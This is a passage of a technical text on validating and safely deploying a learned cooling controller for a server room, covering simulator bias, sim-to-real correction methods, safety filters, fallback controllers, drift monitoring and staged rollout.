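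1. Training picks the policy with the highest M, so its model score is at least that of the truly best policy.
2. The truly best policy is fixed, so on average its model score equals its true score.
3. That true score is at least the true score of the policy that training picked.

On average, therefore, the chosen policy's model score is at least as high as its true score. The gap is zero only if the model's errors never affect the choice. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good candidates, the gap was 6.5 points. A pessimistic penalty can offset this bias only to the extent that it reflects the model's real errors.

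Physics equations have the same problem if the engineer uses them both to optimise and to score the controller, because an error in them affects both steps. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) does this for the water cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and calls the resulting consistency between design and performance prediction a key advantage. In its model, pump power varies with the cube of flow, so halving the flow cuts power to 12.5% of its original value. If the true exponent were 2, power would fall only to 25%, and the optimiser's score would not reveal the difference. Jadhav and Liu do examine exponents of 2, 2.5 and 3, which is a more informative check than the consistency. Their predicted energy saving of 27.8%, with limits on how fast the equipment may change its settings, is still a result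 from the model.

### What a second model can repair

Suppose the engineer trains the controller in a model fitted to the first year's records, then scores it in a second model fitted only to the second year's records. The second model played no part in choosing the policy, so if its errors are independent of the first model's, selection no longer biases the score on average. The chosen policy in the earlier example then scores about 50 instead of 56.5.

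The two models' errors will rarely be independent, since the same operators ran the room in both years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, the second model still overstates the chosen policy by about 3.25 points. The two models can also lack data on the same conditions, as members of an ensemble can, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the result does not depend on chance features of one year's records.

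Selection bias returns if the engineer also uses the second model to choose between policies. If ten policies are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will overstate that policy's performance by about three points on average. The engineer should therefore choose the policy first and score it in the second model only once. Withholding a year for the second model also halves the training data and leaves each model with data from only one August.

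*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to logged data and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in the fit. It covers bandit problems, which are simpler because an action affects the immediate reward but not later states. In a server room, each cooling decision changes the next temperature, so the guarantee does not apply there.

Learned simulators are more convincing for ranking policies than for estimating their failure rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight robot policies in a learned video model, and the resulting ranking closely matched a leaderboard from physical trials. The match improved with more simulated trials.

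### Judging credibility for a stated use

Engineers judge whether a simulator is good enough for a particular decision. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a method for this that other fields can use. The engineer states the question and the model's exact role in answering it, called the *context of use*. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much it influences the decision, compared with other evidence, and on the harm that a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model must be. That evidence includes *verification*, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which compares the results with reality. The engineer must also show that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use.

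NASA says it developed its method after the investigation of the 2003 Columbia accident called for better development, documentation and operation of models. The current edition is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024). Each project sets its own acceptance criteria, and a delegated technical authority approves them. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the standard has 43 mandatory requirements, which projects can tailor to the risk, and rates credibility from level 0 (insufficient evidence) to level 4. For validation, level 4 means that all the simulator's outputs agree well with data from the real system across the system's full operation. A server-room simulator could not reach level 4 for overheating if the room has never overheated.

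The software company ESRD points out that such ratings are ordinal assessments of process maturity, so a level cannot replace an error stated in degrees. The levels are mainly useful for showing what work is missing. An earlier edition required engineers to document whatever they had done and, as NASA quotes it, to state clearly if they had done nothing. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on AI models and an appendix on use statements to the accompanying handbook.

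For the server room, one simulator could be good enough for some of these uses and unfit for others:

| Intended use | Consequence of an error | Validation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding weak controllers before a trial | A wasted trial or a lost saving | Correct ranking of the room's past control settings |
| Searching for failures | A missed failure, which other safeguards must catch | Correct direction and rough size of the response to setpoint tests and recorded faults |
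| Setting a temperature margin | Overheating if the margin is too small | Errors in degrees over several hours, at the highest load and with one unit out |
| Supplying an annual violation rate | Acceptance of an unsafe controller | Comparison with real violations |

The range of loads covered by the validation tests matters as much as the simulator's error. Suppose a simulator is accurate to 0.3°C at loads from 300 to 480 kW, but the safety claim involves a load of 600 kW. If the fans reach full speed at 550 kW, the controller has no cooling in reserve at 600 kW, so the simulator's accuracy at lower loads is little evidence of its accuracy there.

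### Errors of published cooling simulators

Jadhav and Liu, who give the clearest figures, compared their Frontier model with 10-minute records from 2023. In the plant's three active cooling subloops, the root-mean-square error was 1.96 to 2.67% of the mean measured value, and the average bias was within ±2.5%. For a cold aisle averaging 23°C, an error of 2.67% would be 0.6°C, which is small for an energy estimate but more than half of a 1°C safety margin.

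These figures come from 47,186 records, about nine tenths of the year. Jadhav and Liu removed sensor anomalies, maintenance shutdowns and physically inconsistent rows, so the figures describe normal operation. The researchers also report calibrating the model on these records, so an assessor should ask whether any rows were kept back for the test. An assessor should also ask how the plant measured its heat load. The model computes the return temperature from the supply temperature, the heat load and the flow. If the plant's software had calculated the heat load from the flow and both temperatures, the equation would reproduce the measured return temperature almost by definition.

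The validation data also cover a limited range of flows. Frontier's pumps ran at about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer, and the lowest operating flow in the paper is 113 kg/s. Jadhav and Liu found that the plant used 2.9 times the minimum thermally safe flow. If that ratio held in winter, the minimum would be about 69 kg/s, far below anything in the validation data. The model is also built for steady states, so it can predict where a temperature settles but not how high it rises in the half hour after a pump fails.

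Chervonyi and colleagues plot their simulator's output against plant data but give no overall error. They checked that the simulated water gets colder when more chillers run, and that the simulator reproduces the load at which two chillers use less energy than one. These are useful checks of direction, but they call them "not exhaustive". The simulator needs about ten seconds for each five-minute step, so on one machine a simulated year would take 12 days and 1,000 would take 33 years. Estimating how often a rare event occurs would therefore require many machines or a simpler model.

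### Correcting a simulator with real test days

Once the new controller has run on the plant for some days, the owner can combine data from those days with simulation. The engineer re-simulates each real test day with the same starting state, weather and server load, and lets the controller choose its own actions. The average of the real result minus the simulated result estimates the correction for the simulator's bias. Adding it to the average over many other simulated days gives a corrected estimate.

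Suppose the fans used an average of 230 kWh a day on 40 real test days, and 222 kWh in simulations of those days, so the simulator is 8 kWh too low. Over a representative set of other days it predicts 212 kWh, and adding the 8 kWh back gives a corrected estimate of 220 kWh. The 40 test days were evidently more demanding than usual, so the raw average of 230 kWh would have overstated the controller's normal consumption.

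Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, improve on this by scaling the simulated results by a factor β before taking the difference, a technique called *control variates*. With n real days, k additional simulated days and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)),

where σ² is the variance of the real daily results and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same days. If k is very large, the 40 real days are worth 40/(1 − ρ²) days without simulation. That is about 210 days at ρ = 0.9 and 44 days at ρ = 0.3.

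Scaling matters most when the simulator is poor. If real and simulated results vary equally, the unscaled correction gives 40/(2(1 − ρ)) equivalent days, which is 200 at ρ = 0.9 but only 29 at ρ = 0.3. When the correlation ρ is below 0.5, the unscaled correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator. With many simulated days, the best β in this case is ρ. Using that β lowers the fan estimate from 230 to 221 kWh at ρ = 0.9, but only to 227 kWh at ρ = 0.3.

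The gain is smaller in practice because the two years of records supply weather and server load for only 730 days, and simulating the same days again adds no new conditions. With k = 730, the 210 equivalent days fall to about 170. The correlation is also uncertain after 40 days. If the results are roughly normal, a measured 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from 0.82 to 0.95, which corresponds to between 120 and 380 equivalent days.

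The method also assumes that the real days and the additional simulated days are independent samples of the conditions the claim covers, so a correction measured in April may be wrong in August.

### Measured savings for robots and vehicles

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the unscaled correction, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The table compares their results with those of Sim2Val.

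| Test | Real runs | Correlation | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val, cars at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real runs alone |
| Sim2Val, walking robot, speed error | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| SureSim, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | More than 25% of real trials |
| SureSim, general policy, four positions | 60 | 0.59 | More than 20% of real trials |
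| SureSim, general policy, three positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The car result shows what a very accurate simulator can do, since it came from reconstructions of logged drives made under the same driving policy. For the walking robot, Sim2Val trained a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because training used 40 to 50 of the 200 real runs. The paper's claim that the same gain would have needed 38% more real tests appears to leave out those training runs.

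SureSim saves fewer real trials than the variance formula predicts. At a correlation of 0.72, scaling and unlimited simulation would roughly halve the number of real trials. Badithela and colleagues instead used the unscaled difference and an interval valid for small samples, which reduces precision. They argue that this loss is necessary. In their tests, Sim2Val's intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations, because Sim2Val estimates its variance from a few real runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar small-sample correction for fine robot manipulation.

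Exact pairs of real and simulated runs are not always available. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network on data from simulations, other sites or earlier policies, then correct its predictions with real results held out of training. In one test, they had 200 runs of a new driving policy and 1,000 runs of each of five earlier versions. Using the old runs cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, although the test used a simulator in place of the real road. An owner who retrains the server-room controller every quarter could use test days from earlier versions in the same way, but the days in the final estimate must still come from the current controller and the conditions in which it will run.

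Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators to guide the analysis but do not count them as evidence. For each possible value μ of the true average, their method tracks a notional sum of money that starts at 1. Before each real result y, which lies between 0 and 1, the method uses the simulators to choose a stake λ. After seeing the result, it multiplies the sum by 1 + λ(y − μ). If μ is the true average, the sum does not grow on average whatever the stake, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method discards every value whose sum reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

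A bad simulator widens this interval but does not invalidate it, and the owner can check it after every test day and stop at any time. In synthetic tests and on physical robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the comparison methods. With ten or fewer results, they were only 10% narrower. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that a simulator can be "wrong but informative", because predicting the direction of the next result can help even if the predicted size is off.

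### Violations that never happened

None of these methods can correct a simulated violation rate if no real violation has occurred. Suppose the simulator predicts a violation on one day in 10,000, and neither the 40 real test days nor their simulations contain one. All 40 differences are zero, so the corrected estimate is still one in 10,000. Because the differences don't vary, a standard formula would also give the correction an uncertainty of zero. But 40 days without a violation are compatible with a real daily rate as high as 7.2%.

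The betting method has the same limit. Even a perfect simulator cannot lower the upper bound on the violation rate below what the clean days alone support, because the largest permitted stake multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − μ) after each clean day. For the sum to reach 20 after n clean days, (1 − μ)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule of three.

The owner can correct the simulator for a quantity observed more often, such as the average daily peak temperature. Estimating the chance of exceeding 25°C from that average requires an assumption about how often extreme peaks occur, and data from ordinary days are a poor test of that assumption. Sim2Val and X4Val both leave measures of extreme risk to future work.

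### What simulation does well

An engineer can use a simulator to try situations that nobody would create in a working server room. The simulator of Chervonyi and colleagues can add noise and drift to the sensors and vary the weather and the starting conditions. For the server room, useful tests include:

- a cold-aisle sensor that slowly drifts until it reads 1°C too low
- the loss of one cooling unit at 600 kW on the hottest recorded afternoon
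- a frozen temperature reading while a heavy computing job starts
- chilled water that arrives 3°C too warm for two hours

A search program can combine and vary simulated faults to look for cases where the controller fails. Even one failure is useful when the simulator is imprecise, because engineers can check the sequence of events against physics or in a controlled test. A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since the simulator may lack the mechanism that causes one.

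Simulated failures should also resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates dangerous traffic situations and compares their mix of crash types with that of real crashes. The server-room owner has no comparable collection of accidents, but repair tickets and alarm histories can show which faults occur together.

### Whether simulated failure rates belong in a safety case

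Supporters of simulated rates can cite work on road traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) estimates the crash rate of automated vehicles in simulated traffic, adjusting how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The method explicitly assumes that the crash rate from each error is proportional to how often the error occurs. Supporters can also argue that a safety case has to address rare events somehow, and that a number with stated assumptions is easier to challenge than an engineer's unexplained confidence.

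The argument against relying on simulation is that a small modelling choice can greatly change the predicted rate of rare events. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated human drivers whose random variations followed a normal distribution, and saw no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, there would have been about 70. A distribution with more frequent extreme variations reproduced the real rates for both human and automated driving. This result also supports using simulation, since the second model worked. But the researchers could tell it was better only by comparing it with real crash rates, and the server-room owner has no equivalent data for the new controller.

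The objection is stronger for a single plant. A high simulated rate for the server room should count against the controller, but a low one should not by itself support the annual claim. The simulated rate can reasonably be part of a calculation in the safety case if the owner can measure the other parts. Suppose the maintenance log shows eight cooling-unit failures in two years, and the simulator predicts that 1% of such failures lead to a violation. That gives 0.04 violations a year from this cause, which seems to fit within the 5% target. But at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.2 a year, which raises the figure to 0.072. Engineers also need to check the 1% by deliberately switching off a unit, and it would take about 300 such tests without a violation to confirm it at 95% confidence. Thirty clean tests would establish only that the share is below about 10%.

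## Putting limits and a fallback around the controller

Neither records nor simulation can rule out that the learned policy will output a dangerous setting. An owner can still run it if other equipment blocks that setting or corrects its effects in time. The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable backup, which takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to restrict what the learned controller may do, because fully verifying it may not be feasible.

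### The layers in the server room

The invented server room could have five layers between the policy and harm to the servers:

- Fixed limits on the settings. No water valve may close below 30%, or by more than 10 percentage points per step. Valves may open at any speed.
- A *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and alters it if it could lead to a violation. Unlike a shield used in training, it works while the plant runs.
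- A detector of unfamiliar states, which compares the current state and proposed action with the records.
- A *fallback controller*, a trusted conventional controller that takes over when the learned one is rejected. The PID loops that Zhan and colleagues found in most server rooms are the natural choice.
- An independent trip. A thermostat with its own wiring cuts power to the largest computing jobs at 27°C, even if all the software has failed.

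Fixed limits are the easiest layer to verify, but limiting each valve separately does not limit their combined effect. The room could overheat with all 11 valves at 30%, so the owner also needs a minimum for total cooling that rises with the measured server power.

DeepMind (2018) describes similar layers around an AI controller for data-centre cooling. They include two checks of each action, uncertainty estimates, automatic failover to a neutral state and a smooth transfer of control. Operators can also end AI control at any time.

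### One unsafe proposal

Suppose a heavy computing job starts at 14:00, when one cold aisle is at 23.0°C. The policy learned from records that left out the job schedule, so it treats extra cooling as a source of heat and tries to close the aisle's valve from 60% to 20%. With the valve at 60%, the job warms the aisle by 0.3°C per five-minute step. Each additional 10 percentage points of valve opening lowers this rate by 0.1°C per step, but the chilled water takes 15 minutes to have an effect. The example ignores random disturbances.

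| Time | Aisle | Valve set to | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 23.0°C | 50% | The rate limit reduces the closure to 10 points. The filter uses the policy's own model, so it predicts cooling and approves. |
| 14:05 | 23.3°C | 40% | The power meter shows the job. The records contain almost no steps with so much load and so little cooling, so the detector raises an alarm. |
| 14:10 | 23.6°C | 100% | A second alarm in a row triggers the fallback, which opens the valve fully. |
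| 14:15 | 23.9°C | 100% | The extra water has had no effect yet. |
| 14:20 | 24.3°C | 100% | The closure made at 14:00 has added to the warming. |
| 14:25 | 24.8°C | 100% | The closure made at 14:05 has added more. |
| 14:30 | 24.7°C | 100% | The extra water has started to cool the aisle. |

The switch to the fallback came at 1.4°C below the limit, which was only just early enough. If it had come one step later, the policy would have closed the valve to 30% and the aisle would have reached 25.4°C. If the fallback had waited for a reading of 24.5°C, the peak would have been 26.6°C. Without the rate limit, the valve would have closed to its 30% minimum at 14:00, and the aisle would have reached 25.1°C even with the switch at 14:10. If the fallback's command had never reached the valve, the aisle would have reached the trip temperature of 27°C shortly before 14:50.

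The learned controller has to stay within the states from which the fallback can recover. The set of states from which a controller can return the system to its target is called the controller's *region of attraction*. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the certified part of this region limits how much freedom a Simplex system can give the learned controller. They enlarge the certified part by switching between several certified fallback controllers. Their design kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults.

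In the server-room records, the PID loops recover from disturbances, but only from states that arose under their own control. They may never have started with a nearly closed valve and a heavy job. An ordinary PID loop would also open the valve more slowly than the fallback in the table, so the owner has to add the full opening as a separate first step. A PID loop that runs without control of its valve can also accumulate error for hours and then issue an extreme first command when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making its output follow the actual valve setting until the handover.

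### Barrier functions

A simple temperature alarm ignores how fast the aisle is warming and which commands have yet to take effect. A *barrier function* B can include both. It gives each state a number that is positive inside a chosen safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. From every state in the set, at least one available action must satisfy

B(next state) ≥ (1 − α) B(current state),

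where α is between 0 and 1. A single step can then use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin, so a controller that always obeys the inequality never leaves the set. In continuous time the condition is dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0, where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0.

Suppose B is 25 minus the aisle temperature and α is 0.2. The limit on warming in one step is then 0.4°C from 23°C, but only 0.1°C from 24.5°C. But this B is not a valid barrier function for the server room. At 14:15 in the example, the limit is 0.22°C, and earlier commands will warm the aisle by 0.4°C whatever the controller does. A valid B must also depend on the server load and the last three valve settings.

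A filter based on B sends the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality, so it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn such a function from recorded data. They start from a known margin ℓ, such as the distance to an obstacle, and use the rule

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max B(x′)},

where the maximum covers the states x′ that the available actions can lead to. A state is therefore only as safe as its present margin or the best state that can follow it, whichever is lower. Records cannot show the results of actions that nobody took. V-OCBF therefore replaces the maximum with a lopsided average over recorded outcomes, which at the chosen setting penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. The method uses a learned dynamics model only during operation, to find the closest acceptable action.

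Tayal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. A policy that imitated the recorded actions was safe in 48.92% of runs, and adding V-OCBF raised this to 98.28%. Three earlier barrier methods reached 92.5 to 93.6%. When the researchers also trained the barrier through the learned dynamics model, the safety rate fell to 94.64%, which supports keeping that model out of the training.

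The vehicle's data came from random steering, whereas a plant's operators follow rules. Random disturbances could also distort the lopsided average, because an aisle that cooled by luck looks like one the controller could have cooled. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. If no permitted action satisfies the inequality, their filter relaxes it and adds a penalty. In the server room, any relaxation should trigger the fallback.

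### Correcting actions with a convex cost

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) adjust every action instead of only the dangerous ones. They test this on a simulated polymerisation reactor, in which excess heat can start a runaway reaction. They train a network to predict the sum of the deviations from the temperature and concentration setpoints.

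The network is *input-convex*, which means that for any given state the predicted cost is bowl-shaped in the action. The designers ensure this by allowing only non-negative weights on the action's main path through the network, together with convex activation functions that never decrease. Moving down the slope therefore cannot end in a false minimum. If a is the proposed action and η the step size, the corrected action is

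a − η × (slope of the predicted cost at a).

For example, suppose the predicted cost of a valve setting v is 0.001(v − 80)². At v = 40 the slope is −0.08, so a step size of 250 moves the valve to 60%.

The table gives average scores over 100 simulated runs. A score of 0 matches the worst run by the proportional-integral controllers that produced the data, and 100 matches the best. A grade change is a switch from one polymer product to another.

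| Policy | Startup | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction substantially improved the weak policy. It barely changed the strong policy's average score but raised its worst startup score from 72.7 to 81.1.

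An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but the convex network gave steadier corrections. The two networks often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature, so at least one was often wrong. Convexity guarantees that the predicted cost has a single minimum, but that minimum may be in the wrong place. The data were also unusually informative, because the controllers' tuning varied over a tenfold range. The cost measures distance from a setpoint, so the method improves control but doesn't enforce a hard limit.

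Some evidence supports correcting a controller's actions in data centres. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that combined imitation with correction of its proposed actions. This controller had far fewer thermal violations than one trained with penalties in the reward, and still saved substantial power. The survey also warns that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms.

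### Treating model uncertainty as a hazard

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, count an unreliable prediction as a failure in its own right. Their filter, UNISafe, works as follows:

1. Train a model of the robot's camera images on recorded runs, and an ensemble that predicts the same model's next state.
2. Measure the ensemble's disagreement on held-out runs and use conformal prediction to set a threshold. In the simulated tests, a new run from the same source has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold on 95% of its steps.
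3. Mark as failures both the recorded accidents and all predictions with disagreement above the threshold.
4. Use the model to learn how close each state comes to failure even with the best actions, and a safety policy that keeps as far from failure as possible.
5. During operation, replace a dangerous proposal with the safety policy's action. If that action also exceeds the threshold, halt.

UNISafe helped most when accidents were missing from the data. For a simulated car with no failures in its records, an ordinary learned filter classified states with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than chance. UNISafe reached 0.84. With 500 added runs of random driving, some ending in failure, both filters reached 0.97. Even the failure-free records included random steering away from the danger zone, so they varied more than a plant's records usually do.

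On a physical robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a tower of blocks. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the ordinary filter.

The filter also adds protection to a policy trained with pessimism, a penalty for uncertainty. In a simulated block task, such a policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe, trained on the same data, reduced the failure rate to 26%, but a third of the runs then timed out.

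A robot arm can halt safely, but a server room keeps heating up if its controller stops. For a server room, the last step would therefore have to be handing control to the fallback, early enough for it to bring the temperature back to a safe level.

### When the filter shares the policy's errors

A filter trained on the same records as the policy can have the same gaps. In the server-room example, the filter approved both closures because its model had the wrong sign for cooling. Such a filter can also turn a good proposal into a dangerous action. The five linear models from the aisle's single logged rule all have the same wrong sign, so a barrier filter based on them would cut the cooling in a warm aisle even if the policy had proposed more. UNISafe's threshold would not prevent this, because the five models agree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where the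 data look familiar.

One remedy is to give the filter simpler physical rules that are not learned from the records. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends rules such as "a greater heat load never reduces cooling power", to stop a model from learning false patterns. A similar rule for the server room is that opening a valve never warms its own aisle. Physical rules also need no examples of overheating, whereas a controller trained with penalties has to experience enough unsafe states before it learns to avoid them, as Wang, Cao and colleagues note in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

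Suppose the filter uses a heat balance and the server power meter to predict the peak temperature if the fallback takes over at the next step, and requires that peak to be at most 24.5°C. At 14:05 it would predict that closing the valve to 40% leads to a peak of 24.8°C, so it would set the valve to 70%, the smallest opening that meets the requirement.

The 0.5°C margin in this rule allows for errors in the heat balance. The fallback's chilled water first takes effect four steps after the check, so the margin covers underestimating the warming by up to 0.125°C per step. A larger margin covers larger errors but reduces the energy saving, and no practical margin is large enough to cover a sign error in the heat balance.

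The layers also need different sensors. If the cold-aisle sensor reads 1°C too low, the policy, filter, detector and PID loops all receive the same wrong value, and the real peak in the example is 25.8°C instead of 24.8°C. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces such shared failures. The trip therefore needs its own thermometer, and the safety case can credit it as independent only if it has one.

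### Missed alarms and false alarms

A detector of unfamiliar states can miss a dangerous state or reject a safe one, and moving its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Seo and colleagues measured this tradeoff for the simulated car whose records contained no failures.

| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3.3% | 14.8% |
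| Calibrated value | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56.1% | 1.3% |

Conformal calibration limits only false alarms, because the calibration runs contain no unfamiliar states. The researchers could count the missed alarms because they knew the car's true dynamics, but a plant owner does not know the plant's true dynamics.

Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a detector of unfamiliar states on a simulated warehouse vehicle that met new kinds of obstacle. Over about 70 runs, the detector raised few false alarms but missed some of the crashes. Some of the missed crashes, such as collisions with a wall, may have had nothing to do with the new obstacles, and such a detector cannot be expected to catch a policy that fails in a familiar state. They leave open how to connect the detector to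 a fallback.

A low false-alarm rate per step can still be too high for a plant that never stops. If 5% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold, the server room has about 14 false alarms a day. If the detector instead compares each temperature with the prediction from five minutes earlier, and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2°C, limiting false alarms to one a month requires a threshold 0.74°C above the prediction. The computing job adds only 0.3°C per step, so this detector would detect it on only about one step in 70. Adding up successive errors would take half an hour to give an even chance of detection, but the switch to the fallback has to happen within ten minutes. The server power meter is a much better alarm here because it shows the job directly.

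### The harm done by frequent switching

Each false alarm moves control to the fallback and later back. Fourteen false alarms a day would cause more than 10,000 transfers a year, which would wear out valves and might lead operators to disable the detector. Safety filters can cause a similar problem, known as *chattering*, when their corrections switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a disadvantage of these filters.

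Switching can also make the room unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. In an artificial example with two aisles, the learned controller makes the first aisle's next deviation twice the second's current deviation, and the second's next deviation a tenth of the first's current deviation. The fallback does the same with the aisles swapped. Either controller alone reduces every deviation to a fifth of its size in two steps, or ten minutes. But if the fallback acts for one step and the learned controller for the next, a 1°C deviation in the first aisle becomes 2°C in the second and then 4°C in the first.

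The usual remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. For example, the fallback might keep control for at least an hour, and until the aisle has stayed below 23.5°C without an alarm for half an hour. This rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because 14 separate alarms a day would leave the learned controller in charge for at most ten hours. The owner should reduce false alarms with better sensors or more varied data, since a looser threshold would miss more of the dangerous states.

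### Monitoring for drift

Worn equipment and new servers change the room too slowly for an alarm that checks single steps to detect. *Phyllis* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) says the main challenge in deploying learned cooling controllers is adapting quickly to an ever-changing data centre without breaking thermal limits.

An engineer can detect slow changes with a running sum of prediction errors. Let e be the day's average error in degrees, positive when the aisle is warmer than predicted. Each day, the sum S becomes

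max(0, S + e − 0.025),

and the engineer investigates when S exceeds 0.25. If daily averages vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05°C, this rule gives a false alarm about once in two and a half years. It detects a lasting shift of 0.05°C in about ten days. A second sum should track valve openings at matched load and weather, to catch wear that the controller hides.

Drift can also weaken the fallback without anyone noticing, because the fallback rarely runs. In the 14:00 example, a fully open valve turned 0.3°C of warming per step into 0.1°C of cooling. If a fouled coil reduced the valve's effect by 30%, the aisle would still warm by 0.02°C per step with the valve fully open. The switching rule would then be wrong even though the learned controller had not changed. The owner should run the fallback at planned times and measure how quickly it cools the aisles.

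When the monitor detects drift, the owner can tighten the limits or return to the PID loops while engineers find the cause. Retraining immediately could teach the new model to treat a faulty sensor's readings as normal.

### What carries over after retraining

Retraining produces a new policy, even if the software and training method stay the same. Earlier evidence about the plant or the other layers can remain valid.

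| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the trip and the fixed limits | Valid while the equipment is unchanged |
| Setpoint tests of how the room responds | Valid until the room changes |
| Tests of the fallback | Valid only for the starting states tested, which the new policy may leave |
| Filter margins and detector thresholds | In need of new checks, because the new policy visits different states |
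| Performance estimates and days without a violation | Evidence about the old policy only |

New records can also be less informative than the old ones. If the first learned policy always takes the same action in the same state, its records, like a log from a single PID rule, don't show what other actions would have done. The plant's database should store both the policy's proposal and the action that the filter sent. Without the proposals, nobody can tell how often the filter prevented a bad action, and a year without violations may be due more to the filter than to the policy.

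If engineers retrain the detector on the same new data, states that used to raise an alarm may stop doing so. This is appropriate if the room now operates safely in a new way, but not if the data include weeks with a drifting sensor. The owner can keep the old detector running beside the new one and have an engineer explain each case where only the old one raises an alarm.

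## Testing on the real plant in stages

Owners usually give a learned policy control of the plant gradually, so that an early mistake does little damage. The policy first runs alongside the existing controller without affecting the plant, then advises the operators, then controls part of the plant and finally all of it. The fixed limits, filter and fallback stay in place throughout. Before each stage, the owner should write down what would end it, because after two good weeks people may be tempted to explain away an afternoon of high temperatures.

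### Silent running

In silent running, the policy reads the live sensors every five minutes and computes its 22 settings, but the PID loops keep control of the room. Engineers learn whether readings arrive on time, what happens when one is missing, how often the filter would have altered a proposal, and whether the computer is fast enough. The controller that Luo and colleagues ran in two commercial chiller plants had to score up to 100,000 combinations of settings and choose one within a minute.

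Engineers should record the commands that would have reached the equipment, which may differ from the policy's output. Zhan and colleagues send each cooling unit the average of the policy's last five outputs, to avoid abrupt changes. With one output every five minutes, a jump to full cooling takes 20 minutes to reach the valve in full. If the owner changes this smoothing after the trial, the plant will run a different controller from the one tested.

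Silent running never tests the consequences of the policy's own actions. Suppose the aisle whose log always followed a = −0.4s is really the plant with A = 0.5 and B = −0.5. While the PID loop controls the aisle, every deviation shrinks by 30% per step. The new rule, a = −1.2s, would always propose a correction in the same direction as the PID loop's but three times as large, which an engineer might reasonably see as just a faster response. Once the rule takes control, a deviation of 0.2°C grows to 2°C within two hours.

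If the policy's inputs include recent valve settings, those inputs also change at the handover, because the settings come from the PID loops during silent running and from the policy itself afterwards.

The engineers should end this stage and rework the policy if its outputs arrive late, fall outside the fixed limits, or include a cut in cooling under rising server load that nobody can explain. A month without these problems is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in that month.

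### Advising the operators

In the next stage, operators see the policy's proposals on a screen and decide whether to apply them. The policy's choices now affect the plant, but a person can reject a bad one. DeepThermal, the boiler system, works this way. Its screen shows each control's current value with the recommended value underneath, and marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow.

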